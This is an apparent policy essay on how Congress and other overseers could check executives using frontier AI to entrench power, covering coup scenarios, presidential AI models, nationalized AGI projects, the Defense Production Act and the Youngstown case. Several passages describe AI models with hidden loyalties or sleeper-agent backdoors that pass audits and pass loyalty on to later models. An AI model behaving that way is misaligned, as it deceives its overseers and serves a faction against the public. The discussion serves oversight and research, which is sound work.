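# Legislative Oversight of Governments That Could Use Frontier AI to Entrench Their Own Power

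## How officials could use AI to entrench power, and who can check them

Through legislative oversight, a congress or parliament monitors how the executive carries out the law and spends public money. The executive is the president or cabinet and the departments, armed forces and agencies under them. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, gives legislatures something new to oversee. Governments buy these models and have begun to control who else may have them, and some people want governments to build them.

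Many AI safety proposals rely on officials to test models, hold back dangerous ones and punish misuse, but officials have motives of their own and could use AI to entrench themselves. Entrenchment is the use of office to make one's hold on power hard for elections, courts or legislatures to break. A president who wants to outstay a term limit, or a general who wants to remove the president, has always needed many people to cooperate, and some of them have always refused, stalled or talked to a reporter. AI could do much of the work for which leaders have needed these people.

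Outsiders have trouble telling how much governments already use AI. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) measured this indirectly by searching public documents for the traces that language models leave in prose. It found almost none in 2021, but by 2026 four of the ten government-related sources it tracked showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing. The method covers only what governments publish, so it misses the military and police uses that matter most here.

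### Seizing power with fewer people

Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, warns in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could seize power by using AI to do work that once needed many willing people. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, because the rest of the army didn't intervene. Mature democracies have mostly avoided coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The report examines what happens when machines replace soldiers and identifies three risk factors.

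One way officials could entrench power is through an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Suppose a country buys robot soldiers during a standoff with a rival. The head of state insists that they must obey him as commander-in-chief, and the engineers train them to follow both the law and his orders without specifying which takes priority when the two conflict. Even if nobody is planning a coup, this gap makes one possible later. Forethought expects such gaps, partly because leaders can use their legitimate authority to push for them, and partly because the correct instruction is hard to write, for example when a court and a president disagree about what is legal. War or a pandemic would leave less time for anyone to object. A president could also replace civil servants with AI systems that put presidential directives first and run only minimal legal checks, then use them for surveillance,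 censorship and the pursuit of opponents.

A model could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the institution that bought it while working for someone else. Forethought considers company executives the most likely to arrange this because they control the training, but an official or a foreign spy could also do it. A weapon with a hidden loyalty may pass every test before the military buys it. By April 2025, researchers had already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal an aim until they can act on it, but these deceptions were still crude and easy to find. Detection gets harder if one developer's models are far more capable than the auditors' own, and a compromised generation of models could pass its loyalty on to the next.

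Another danger is exclusive access to the strongest models, which heads of state and military leaders can demand for themselves and withhold from everyone else on national security grounds. In one of the report's scenarios, a president and a handful of officials hold the only first-rate hacking models while the army is automating. When the legislature resists him, he hacks the army's systems, disables some and uses the others to impose martial law. In another scenario, which doesn't involve the army, the president uses his private models to win landslides, choose which opponents to sue, and stage a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power so that he can claim emergency powers. Exclusive access also makes the other dangers worse, since a leader with superhuman AI advisers can ask them how to get obedient systems into the army and whether those systems would really follow him.

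Forethought wrote that these scenarios assume capabilities far beyond those of early 2025 models, and its advice to governments is for the period before such capabilities arrive. Governments should use procurement contracts, regulation and statute to require developers to train models that follow the law and to audit them for hidden loyalties. They should build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Government AI should not serve any party's interest. Armies should buy from several independent suppliers, and no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. This might mean keeping lower-ranking officers in charge of small groups of machines or requiring several officials to approve a large operation. Legislators from every major party should learn what the strongest models can do and who is using them, even when secrecy prevents publication.

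Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that most would-be usurpers are opportunists who will not act without an opening. It adds that a government cannot remove some safeguards unilaterally, and gives the supplier's contract terms as the leading example. That second argument is less convincing now. A year later, O'Keefe and colleagues, three legal scholars discussed below, listed government attempts to coerce AI companies into removing safeguards among the strains on the American constitutional order.

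### More power for a president who breaks no law

Officials could entrench their power without a coup or superhuman AI. In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a Minnesota law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, described five ways AI could concentrate power in the American presidency. He thinks all five fit within current constitutional doctrine and need only the AI available in 2025 or the few years after.

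Rozenshtein begins with *emergency powers*. Presidents claim them under the Constitution and under statutes, and courts usually defer. More than 40 declared national emergencies were in effect when he spoke. In the past, these powers were limited because wars and crises ended. AI gives foreign attackers a cheap and permanent way to threaten power grids and banks, so the emergency could last indefinitely. Rozenshtein imagines a cyberattack that ends in 48 hours, after which nobody dismantles the system set up to monitor all network traffic.

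*Perfect enforcement* removes a little-noticed restraint on officials, which is that they lack the staff to pursue most violations of the law. American law contains thousands of crimes and millions of regulations, and legislators set harsh penalties on the assumption that most violations will be ignored. If a single AI system could find every visa overstay and generate an enforcement action for each, the president could say that he was only executing the laws Congress wrote, but the total punishment would far exceed anything Congress had in mind. The legal objections are weaker than one might expect. A machine that treats identical cases identically might satisfy equal protection better than a human police force does.

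With *information dominance*, the president uses AI to flood public debate. The First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech, and until recently the cost of writers and airtime limited its volume. Rozenshtein gives a hypothetical American example in which a White House system responds to a scandal in 2027 by sending each voter a different story. His real example is the Chinese company GoLaxy. Leaked documents describe its software as monitoring millions of posts a day and writing personalized replies. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) identifies a similar danger in federal agencies, though it otherwise favors AI tools that explain complicated agency proposals to the public. The agency would control the tool and could tune it to persuade people rather than inform them.

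The next mechanism rests on what Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, named the *double black box*, an opaque AI system inside a secret government program, where outsiders can examine neither. Her Just Security essay, *The Double Black Box*, argues that the two kinds of opacity compound each other. Overseers of secret programs already struggle to learn what an agency did and whether it was legal. Now they must also work out whether it was lawful to use a tool that its own operators can't explain, and who answers for its mistakes. Faiza Patel (2025), reviewing Deeks's later book in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, writes that members of a congressional committee may not know how much autonomy a weapon had when it hit the wrong target, or whether an AI tool produced the intelligence report on their desks, and so may not know which incidents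 to investigate.

Speed makes this worse. In Rozenshtein's example, a foreign AI probes the electrical grid at 3:47 a.m. American military software detects it in 30 milliseconds, picks a counterattack from options that commanders approved in advance, and knocks out foreign air defenses within three minutes. An officer learns of it at 3:51. The president is told at breakfast, and congressional leaders find out from CNN.

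Rozenshtein's last mechanism is *control of the executive branch itself*. The unitary executive theory holds that all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to direct everyone who wields it. Lawyers dispute the theory, but in practice it has hardly mattered, because one person cannot supervise nearly three million employees. Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower, used to the army, would give orders as president and see nothing happen. Rozenshtein proposes a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts, through which every official would have to clear decisions. Aides would occasionally show the president a sample of its rulings to correct its drift. This would in effect extend the president's control to decisions as small as individual wetlands permits. The one crude trial of something similar came in 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency,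 a cost-cutting office under President Trump, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email offering them deferred resignation. Rozenshtein later admitted that he did not know how far the office got with such work.

Control of this kind would make emergency powers, enforcement, propaganda and secret operations easier to use at once. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), Jason DiNapoli, an army lawyer, thinks Rozenshtein has the direction of flow wrong. He expects the real gain in power to come from information moving up to one model in the Oval Office. That model would have separate agents for areas such as defense, the treasury and legal analysis, each with its own classified and public data. DiNapoli observes that chief executives of companies already use AI this way, and argues that a president will not want to know less than they do.

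The disagreement affects where overseers have to look. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a published conversation with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, Rozenshtein says a presidential model would be least useful in the White House, where people can handle the small number of decisions, and most useful deep in the bureaucracy. In the bureaucracy, inspectors general can ask for records and citizens can sue over a denied benefit, but the White House has no inspector general. Most rules on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which DiNapoli notes do not legally bind the president. The constraints that do bind him are fewer: the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, the Presidential Records Act, and perhaps a constitutional duty to make certain decisions personally. DiNapoli suggests that Congress could refuse to fund a presidential model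 unless it preserved its prompts, outputs and logs, though a president could still claim executive privilege over them.

### The checks that ran on people

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) identifies four existing restraints that AI weakens. The oldest is officials' refusal to carry out unlawful orders. Officials have some legal protection when they refuse, and they may do so out of conscience or fear of prosecution under the next president. Soldiers' reluctance helped defeat a declaration of martial law in South Korea in 2024. An AI system has none of these reasons to hesitate unless somebody builds one in. Law-following AI would be designed to refuse unlawful actions even when its user orders them.

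When AI systems replace government employees, fewer people are in a position to expose abuses or refuse to take part in them. Congress and the public learned of the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because insiders disclosed them. Agencies will build their AI systems to keep secrets, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect officials to give their most controversial work to these systems because they cannot leak it.

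The other two effects fall mainly on the courts. A judge can't stop an unlawful program that has already finished, and software can act on a hundred thousand people before a lawyer files the first motion. Victims can still seek damages, but these are hard to win from the federal government and may not repair the harm. Victims also have to know whom to sue. People can see that a masked immigration agent is an agent of some kind, but software that breaks into a rival politician's email can do so without leaving any sign that a government ran it.

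None of this has been observed at scale. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI had yet to transform the executive branch. They expect government AI systems to obey orders and not leak "by default", meaning unless someone asks for a different design. Engineers could design a system to report to a committee of Congress or to obey a court order automatically, and the three authors list both ideas as questions for research.

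### The case for an obedient bureaucracy

In the published conversation, Goldsmith put the main objection to Rozenshtein, which is that voters elect the president, not the bureaucracy. Presidents since Jefferson have tried to make the departments follow their wishes, and a civil servant who quietly blocks a policy that people voted for is hardly serving democracy. Goldsmith asked why anyone should speak of dictatorship if AI operates within the law and carries out an elected president's program.

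Rozenshtein answered that the argument depended mostly on the words "within the law". Nobody yet knows how to train a model to follow the law reliably, or whether Congress has the power and the will to require it. He also suggested that anyone who likes the idea imagine the same system in the hands of the president they most dislike. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but Goldsmith is still partly right. An election can justify a president's control over lawful policy, but not hiding what the government does from the legislature and the voters, who need that information to judge him. The objection therefore applies most to alarm at a responsive civil service, and hardly at all to the worries about leaks, secrecy and attribution.

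Friction also delays benefits, makes decisions uneven and makes enforcement depend on which official handles the case. Rozenshtein, who calls himself the farthest thing from an AI skeptic, thinks AI could bring faster service, better compliance and less bias, and O'Keefe and colleagues say that an executive with more capable tools is not inherently a problem. Goldsmith was very skeptical that the US government could build such a system within three to five years. He also pointed out that presidents learn things from arguments between agencies that a model of their existing preferences would not teach them. Rozenshtein partly conceded the point about timing but made the more modest claim that even a 10 percent gain in presidential power would be a very big deal, given how much more powerful the presidency already is than Congress.

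The remaining argument is competition with rivals abroad. China has planned since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and an army that holds back while another automates may lose. Few people in Washington dispute this, which makes oversight harder. Patel, following Deeks, observes that because both parties agree on competing with China, Congress has little appetite for questioning the tools. Rozenshtein fears that the race could become a permanent excuse for keeping Congress out, on the grounds that deliberation is slow and openness helps the enemy. But the race is a much stronger reason to adopt military AI quickly than to let one person control it, since an army with several suppliers and several people in command can still fight.

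### What the overseers have to work with

In 1792 the House of Representatives set up a committee to investigate General Arthur St. Clair's disastrous defeat in the Northwest Territory. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) treats this as the first formal congressional investigation of the executive. President Washington consulted his cabinet and decided that a president may refuse to release papers if doing so would injure the public, but he gave the House the papers in this case. Both Congress's claim to information from the executive and the president's claim to a right to withhold it go back to that episode.

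Congress's strongest tool is legislation, which it can use to create an agency, abolish it, or forbid it to use AI for a given purpose. But the president can veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Appropriations partly avoid this problem. No money leaves the Treasury without a law, and Congress can attach conditions to it, even ones as narrow as a ban on first-class travel. A president who vetoes a spending bill to escape one condition also loses the rest of the money in the bill.

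Congress can use hearings and subpoenas to demand testimony and documents on almost any subject it could legislate about. In the House, most committee chairs can issue a subpoena alone. In most Senate committees, the chair needs the agreement of the senior member of the other party or a vote. Enforcement is the weak point. Either house can refer a defiant official for criminal prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and the Congressional Research Service sees no credible threat of prosecution when the official is following the sitting president's orders. Congress can sue instead, but that takes time. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in 2019 and did not hear from him until 2021, in a negotiated closed-door interview. Each house also has an inherent power to arrest people who obstruct it, but neither seems to have used it since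 the 1930s.

Confirmation lets the Senate question nominees for senior posts and extract promises from them, but gives it little control over them once they are in office. Congress can remove a president or other official through impeachment, which takes a majority vote in the House, and conviction, which takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The House has impeached at least 22 times, and the Senate has convicted eight people, all of them judges.

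How Congress decides where to use these tools matters as much as the tools themselves. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators inspect agencies on their own initiative, from "fire alarms", in which they wait for citizens, interest groups or the press to complain. The Congressional Research Service still uses the distinction, and acknowledges that Congress cannot directly monitor millions of federal employees and contractors. Fire alarms depend on people who can see problems and report them. If AI systems replace the employees who used to do this, Congress will have to rely more on patrols, in the same places where secrecy makes them hardest to carry out.

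Courts can order an official to stop more quickly than Congress can. A preliminary injunction halts a policy while the case goes on. Judge Rita Lin granted one to the AI company Anthropic on March 26, 2026, in its dispute with the Department of Defense. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) opens its case for new legislation with this episode. But a court must wait for a plaintiff with standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury of their own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Anthropic knew what the government had done to it, but a person selected for surveillance by a classified model may never find out. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers and journalists who feared secret wiretaps lacked standing because they could not show that the government was listening to them. Deeks told an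 audience at Carnegie Mellon University that Congress and the courts are the two main overseers of national security AI and that both are reactive.

An inspector general is an official inside a US agency who audits and investigates it and reports to its head and to Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the audit agency that works for Congress. Federal law entitles both to see agency files, which is where their audits start. Inspectors general can subpoena documents from contractors, and the GAO can sue an agency that refuses to hand over records, although it cannot sue over some intelligence records. Neither can order an agency to switch anything off, so someone else has to act on what they find. The president can also fire inspectors general, and O'Keefe and colleagues list mass dismissals among the strains.

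Keeping more records also has a downside. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) sets out a formal model in which one government adopts AI-assisted procedures that outsiders can easily inspect, and a successor inherits them. The features that help an auditor understand the administration can also help a hostile new executive manipulate it without openly defying the rules.

Most of this assumes that voters choose the president and legislature separately. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's or Australia's, the cabinet holds office only while it has the confidence of the lower house. A simple majority can remove it without proving a crime. Ministers usually sit in parliament and must regularly answer questions there. But that majority normally belongs to the cabinet's own party or coalition, and its members risk their careers by rebelling. The hard questions therefore come mostly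 from the opposition, a few independent-minded members on the government side, and the auditors. A prime minister with a secure majority also has less need to evade the law than a president facing a hostile Congress, because that majority can change the law. British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament.

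## A government-run or nationalized AGI project

The most direct way for an executive to get exclusive access to the strongest models would be to run the only project that builds them. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body whose members congressional leaders appoint, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most intellectual work. The commission also wanted multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies, and a Pentagon rating that would move AI orders ahead of a supplier's other orders. Its recommendation did not mention oversight. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites the recommendation as an example of the greater control Washington may seek over AI development.

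Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One difference that matters a great deal to a legislature is that no private company was building an atomic bomb in 1942, so the government had none to take over. Frontier AI already belongs to companies with shareholders, customers and lawyers, and a government that wants a single project has to deal with those companies.

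### What exists in 2026

The closest thing to a government-run AGI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Under the order, the Department of Energy must combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one platform, where researchers can train scientific models and run AI agents that test hypotheses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed agreements to take part. Genesis is therefore a customer and partner of the frontier companies, and its stated aim is faster research in fields such as fusion and materials. But Trump started it without a new statute, and the order requires an annual report to the president but not to Congress.

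Proposals for public ownership of AI companies multiplied in 2026, from people who agree on little else. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill in June to take half the equity of large AI companies. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had floated the idea of leading AI companies giving the government a 5 percent stake. In August, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) argued that market incentives had already turned both companies away from the public interest they were founded to serve. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump, asked by TIME about stakes in the two companies, said "I might. Maybe I could do that."

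Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, warned his peers that those who wanted to nationalize the labs had momentum. It also reported that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, joked that he could almost support Senator Sanders's bill as a "stupidity tax" on the industry, but did not back it and warned against nationalization.

### New legislation

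An act of Congress would be the most secure legal basis for a national project and would give legislators the most say over it. They could create an agency, buy out the companies, decide who runs the project and attach conditions to all of its funding. The president's only formal power over the bill would be to sign or veto it.

Congress could still legislate away its own role. Senator Sanders's bill, meant to give the public a share of AI profits, would place half the shares of every large AI company under public ownership. It would apply to AI companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue, according to Columbia Gorge News, and had no cosponsors when he announced it. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund that paid Americans a 5 percent annual dividend, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). The president would nominate all seven commissioners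 overseeing the fund, subject to Senate confirmation. If the fund could vote its shares, people the president had picked would control half of every large AI company.

Without any new law, a president can redirect an existing department and sign contracts with money Congress has already appropriated, as Trump did with Genesis. A president could start a frontier project quietly this way, but the cost would make it very hard to keep the project at the frontier without asking Congress for more money. Fortune reported that in May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at almost $47 billion a year and the company was only just becoming profitable. It was therefore spending at a rate close to the Energy Department's entire annual budget.

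### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* describes the powers that remain. Title I lets the president allocate scarce materials and services, and require businesses to accept government contracts and put them first. Title III lets him expand production through loans, loan guarantees and purchases. He generally has to make a formal determination before using Title III, as Trump did in April 2026 for natural gas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Congress does not vote on that determination.

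Of the Act's powers, only the allocation power could produce a single project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president might reserve so much computing power for a government effort that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would still belong to their shareholders but could no longer compete. The Act's literal wording seems to allow this, but Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges disagreement about whether it is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

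In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) concluded that whether the Act allowed this depended on what exactly the government was demanding, and that the statute's ambiguities helped both sides. An order for a model the company already sells looks much like an order for ordinary goods such as steel plate, while an order to retrain the model to do things its maker forbids looks more like forcing the company's engineers to work for the government. No court ruled on the question because the administration apparently dropped the threat within days, as Lawfare reported. In September, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported experts' warnings that these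 laws had still not been tested against frontier models.

Congress's main leverage over the Act is that it expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and a recent lapse in October and November 2025. According to Phillips, the Act was due to expire again in December 2026. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend it for five years and change some of its terms, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), warned that using the Act against American companies would shatter the bipartisan consensus behind it. That risk gives a president some reason for restraint. But the government also uses the Act to equip hospitals in pandemics and obtain ammunition in wars, so members who object to one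 use have to threaten all the others.

### Equity stakes

A president can gain influence over a company without taking it over. The Cato Institute (2026) counts more than 20 private companies in which the Trump administration had taken or announced stakes by June 2026, using various agencies and legal theories. The Pentagon bought 15 percent of MP Materials, which mines rare earths, for $400 million. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes*, finds that the department never stated a legal basis for its investments and that the likely ones do not justify them. The government also converted $5.7 billion in unpaid grants and $3.2 billion from a defense program into a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel. Financier Worldwide's *The legal playbook behind America’s new industrial equity deals* notes that the administration gave no explicit legal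 basis for the Intel stake either.

Members of Congress disagreed about what to do. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the legal basis "questionable" at a hearing covered by Defense One (2026). According to an unnamed source in *Congress rejected Pentagon office's equity power* (Mueller, 2026), Congress also declined to pass proposals that would have let the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital take equity, and thereby told the office that it lacked the authority. Yet in June a Senate panel included equity investments in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) describes an oversight board and required briefings. The draft would also create an account for investments of up to $500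 million in minerals, chemicals and batteries, according to Reason's *Trump has used taxpayer money to purchase stakes in dozens of companies* (2026). A November letter urged the armed services committees not to write such ownership into law, according to the R Street Institute's *Coalition Warns Against Plan to Codify Government Ownership of Equity Stakes* (2026).

A government stake in an AI lab would be harder to arrange than the one in Intel. The government owed Intel money and could turn the debt into shares, but it is mostly a customer of AI labs. A transfer of OpenAI shares would at minimum require Congress to establish a sovereign wealth fund, according to the American Action Forum's *AI brought to you by the feds*. A president might try to accept shares without such a fund if the company volunteered them, and a company that depends on federal contracts and on official goodwill toward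 its next model has reasons to do so.

The size of the government's stake matters less than the rights attached to it. The government's shares in Intel are largely passive, but in the 2025 sale of US Steel to Nippon Steel it took a single "golden share", which pays nothing but lets the president block decisions such as closing plants or moving production abroad. A similar share in an AI company could cover decisions about who gets its best model, or whether it may refuse a military order. The share would also outlast the presidency of whoever negotiated it. *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) reports that progressives, looking ahead to 2028, are already considering how to use government stakes for their own goals.

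### Seizure and the steel case

A president who could neither buy a company nor compel it to cooperate might seize it. In April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike while American troops were fighting in Korea, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Truman cited no statute and relied on his powers as president and commander-in-chief. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, and he gave the mills back.

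Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has had more influence than the majority's. Jackson sorted presidential actions by what Congress had said about them:

- **Congress has authorized the action.** The president's power is at its greatest, because he has his own authority plus everything Congress can delegate. A court will stop him only if the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
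- **Congress has been silent.** The president has only his own powers, but he may share some authority with Congress in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The outcome tends to depend on events and on whether Congress objects.
- **Congress has opposed the action, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb". He wins only if the Constitution gives him a power over the subject that Congress cannot take away.

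Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had already provided other procedures for taking industrial property. Other justices pointed out that Congress had considered a seizure power for labor disputes in 1947 and rejected it.

If Congress passed a law nationalizing an AI company, the company could demand just compensation under the Fifth Amendment but would struggle to stop the takeover. Without such a law, a president could turn to a surviving section of the 1948 draft law, which lets him place compulsory orders for goods the armed forces need and take over a plant that refuses to fill them. His lawyers would have to argue that a model counts as one of the "articles or materials" the section covers, and that a laboratory or data center is the kind of facility Congress meant to cover.

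As a fallback, the government's lawyers would argue that Congress has been silent about AI companies. The history of the Defense Production Act weakens that argument. The original Act let the president requisition private property for national defense. That power was still in force in 1952, when Truman's lawyers called its procedure too cumbersome for the crisis, and Congress let it expire in 1953. The government could answer that letting a power lapse does not forbid its use. The company has the better argument, because Congress has renewed the rest of the Act dozens of times without restoring requisition.

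Equity stakes are closer to the twilight zone, where legislators' conduct can change the law. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a president's settlement of claims against Iran partly because Congress had long tolerated similar settlements. If Congress tolerates dozens of unexplained shareholdings, a future administration can cite that tolerance when it takes shares in an AI lab. That argument would be much harder to make if Congress had clearly objected or passed a statute limiting the practice.

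A court victory might also come too late to matter. The Supreme Court decided *Youngstown* only 55 days after Truman seized the steel mills, and the mills could still be returned to their owners. Officials who controlled an AI company for that long could copy its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A judge could order them to delete the copies but would have trouble checking that they had. The company's researchers could resign, however, and without them a seized lab would soon fall behind unless its AI could already do their work.

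### A design for safety, tested against the people in charge

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the government has already centralized AGI development and asks how to make the project less dangerous. The paper draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance and proposes seven features for the project. The proposal centers on a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority granted by Congress. Before the project trained a large new model, used it internally or gave it access to more systems, the technical teams would present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the step is safe. A supermajority of the board would have to approve the step.

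The suggested model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The safety board can only make recommendations, whereas the AGI board could veto decisions.

| Feature | How it would work | Whom it guards against |
|---|---|---|
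| Information escalation | Staff report dangerous capabilities to the board, auditors and senior officials, and can dissent through a representative who conceals their identity | Accidents, and officials too if whistleblowers can reach Congress |
| Pause protocols | Any technical worker can briefly halt a training run, and the president can halt one alone | Accidents |
| Board oversight | Experts approve or block training and internal use | Accidents, and officials who want to skip safety checks |
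| Audit and risk monitoring | A special inspector general examines safety practices, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe | Accidents, and officials if the findings leave the executive |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track foreign projects and prepare for crises, including an internal coup | Mostly foreign rivals |
| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check compliance with AI treaties | Foreign cheating, and American cheating if other countries may inspect |
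| Automated research plan | The board limits the authority of AI researchers and how much they may speed up the work | Loss of control over AI |

Most of these features would help a conscientious president but do little to restrain an ambitious one. The board is the exception, but Hastings-Woodhouse deliberately limits it as far as possible to technical safety and leaves decisions about using the finished system to others. This is reasonable, because giving a handful of unelected experts a veto over national strategy would itself concentrate power. But it means that a model that reliably obeys the president could pass every checkpoint, even if he meant to use it against his opponents.

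The plan for an internal coup has a similar gap. It covers a group inside the project trying to seize power, and suggests emergency shutdowns or military intervention. The office that prepared the plan could sit in the Defense Department. If the president led the coup, he would control the office, the shutdown order and the troops. Hastings-Woodhouse says the concentration of power deserves serious consideration but puts it outside the paper's scope, so the gap is more an omission for others to fill than a mistake.

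### Forethought's list

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* calls for someone to prepare a "coup-proof" template for a government AGI project in advance, because a government will probably design such a project during a crisis, when officials will use whatever template is available. The paper suggests governance boards with several stakeholders, oversight that works under classification, sunset clauses, mandatory outside audits and guarantees of access, but it doesn't combine them into a finished plan. How effective each of these measures would be depends on who controls the appointments.

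Reserving seats on an oversight board for both parties does not stop a president from choosing the most pliable members of the other party, leaving that party's seats empty or firing members who object. President Trump dismissed a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025, and that year the Supreme Court let several similar firings take effect while the lawsuits continued. Congress can't solve the problem by appointing the members itself, because the Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that people whom congressional leaders appoint may not exercise significant executive authority. Congress could instead create a board with binding authority over the project, whose members the president nominates, and a separate commission that Congress appoints. The commission would have a legal right to attend the board's meetings, read its papers and report back to Congress.

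An auditor of a classified AGI project needs a security clearance, a secure room and someone to send the report to. A president who controls all three can delay the audit without forbidding it, and can end the auditor's contract if the executive branch did the hiring. Audits would restrain the president much more if the law named the Government Accountability Office (GAO) as the auditor, required the project to admit the GAO's cleared staff, and required the findings to go to members of Congress from both parties without the board's permission. The GAO would need to hire people who can examine a frontier model, and might need another company's model to help them.

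**Sunset clauses** are the hardest safeguard for a president to evade through appointments. When authority expires, the president needs a majority in each house to get it back, whereas Congress might have to override a veto to revoke it early. But the Defense Production Act has been renewed 53 times, which suggests that legislators get used to extending powers that a whole industry relies on. A trained model also keeps working after its statute lapses, so the clause would have to end the project's funding and the right to operate the model as well as the project's charter, and outsiders would have to be able to confirm the shutdown.

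**Guaranteed access.** Forethought includes guaranteed access to prevent one company from controlling the whole technology, from chips to models. That protects other companies, and perhaps the government, but it doesn't prevent the president from having exclusive access. Congress could extend the guarantee to the legislature and the courts, so that they get the same models at the same time. If their access ran through a White House account, an official could switch it off when they needed it. A copy on machines run by a congressional agency would be much safer for them, but it would give foreign spies another place to steal the model from.

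### One project or several

One argument for a single public project is that it would be easier to oversee. It would be subject to inspectors general, the GAO and an annual budget vote, and citizens could request some of its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Private labs aren't subject to these checks in the same way, and committees with small staffs can't keep track of the secrets of several labs. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a single project could set one threshold for stopping work, without the risk that a less careful competitor would ignore it. Another argument is that a few technology companies already hold a great deal of power that voters didn't give them.

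Secrecy could weaken legislative oversight of a government AGI project, as it did with the Manhattan Project. Congress spent about $2 billion on that project, but only a few members knew what the money was for. Congress later created better oversight through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, but only after the war had ended and the bomb was public knowledge.

The reply is that having separate companies offers some protection when oversight fails. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms in 2026 because it was a separate company with other customers and access to the courts. The head of a government lab who refused the same order could be fired that day. Rival labs also give researchers somewhere to go if they quit, and give auditors comparably strong models to use when checking for hidden loyalties. A single project that absorbed the industry would remove these protections while giving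 the president the strongest AI.

Having several companies does not guarantee that any of them will resist, since they may all want the same contracts or fear the same official. Even so, the loss of rivals is the more serious objection, because the advantages of a public project depend on overseers who are willing and able to act, and rivals matter most when overseers are not. Congress could keep some of the benefits of both arrangements by funding a public project but forbidding it to monopolize computing power or hire researchers under terms that stop them from leaving. The project and the companies would then continue to race each other, which many supporters of centralization want to end.

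## How Congress oversaw atomic energy and covert action

Congress has twice built special oversight for executive programs that were secret and dangerous. In 1946 it put atomic energy under one very powerful committee. In the 1970s it created two committees and a court to oversee intelligence, and it later tightened the rules for reporting covert operations to Congress. The 9/11 Commission suggested in 2004 that Congress consider the atomic energy committee as a model for intelligence oversight, and Ashley Deeks proposes a law for military and intelligence AI modeled on the covert action law.

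### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

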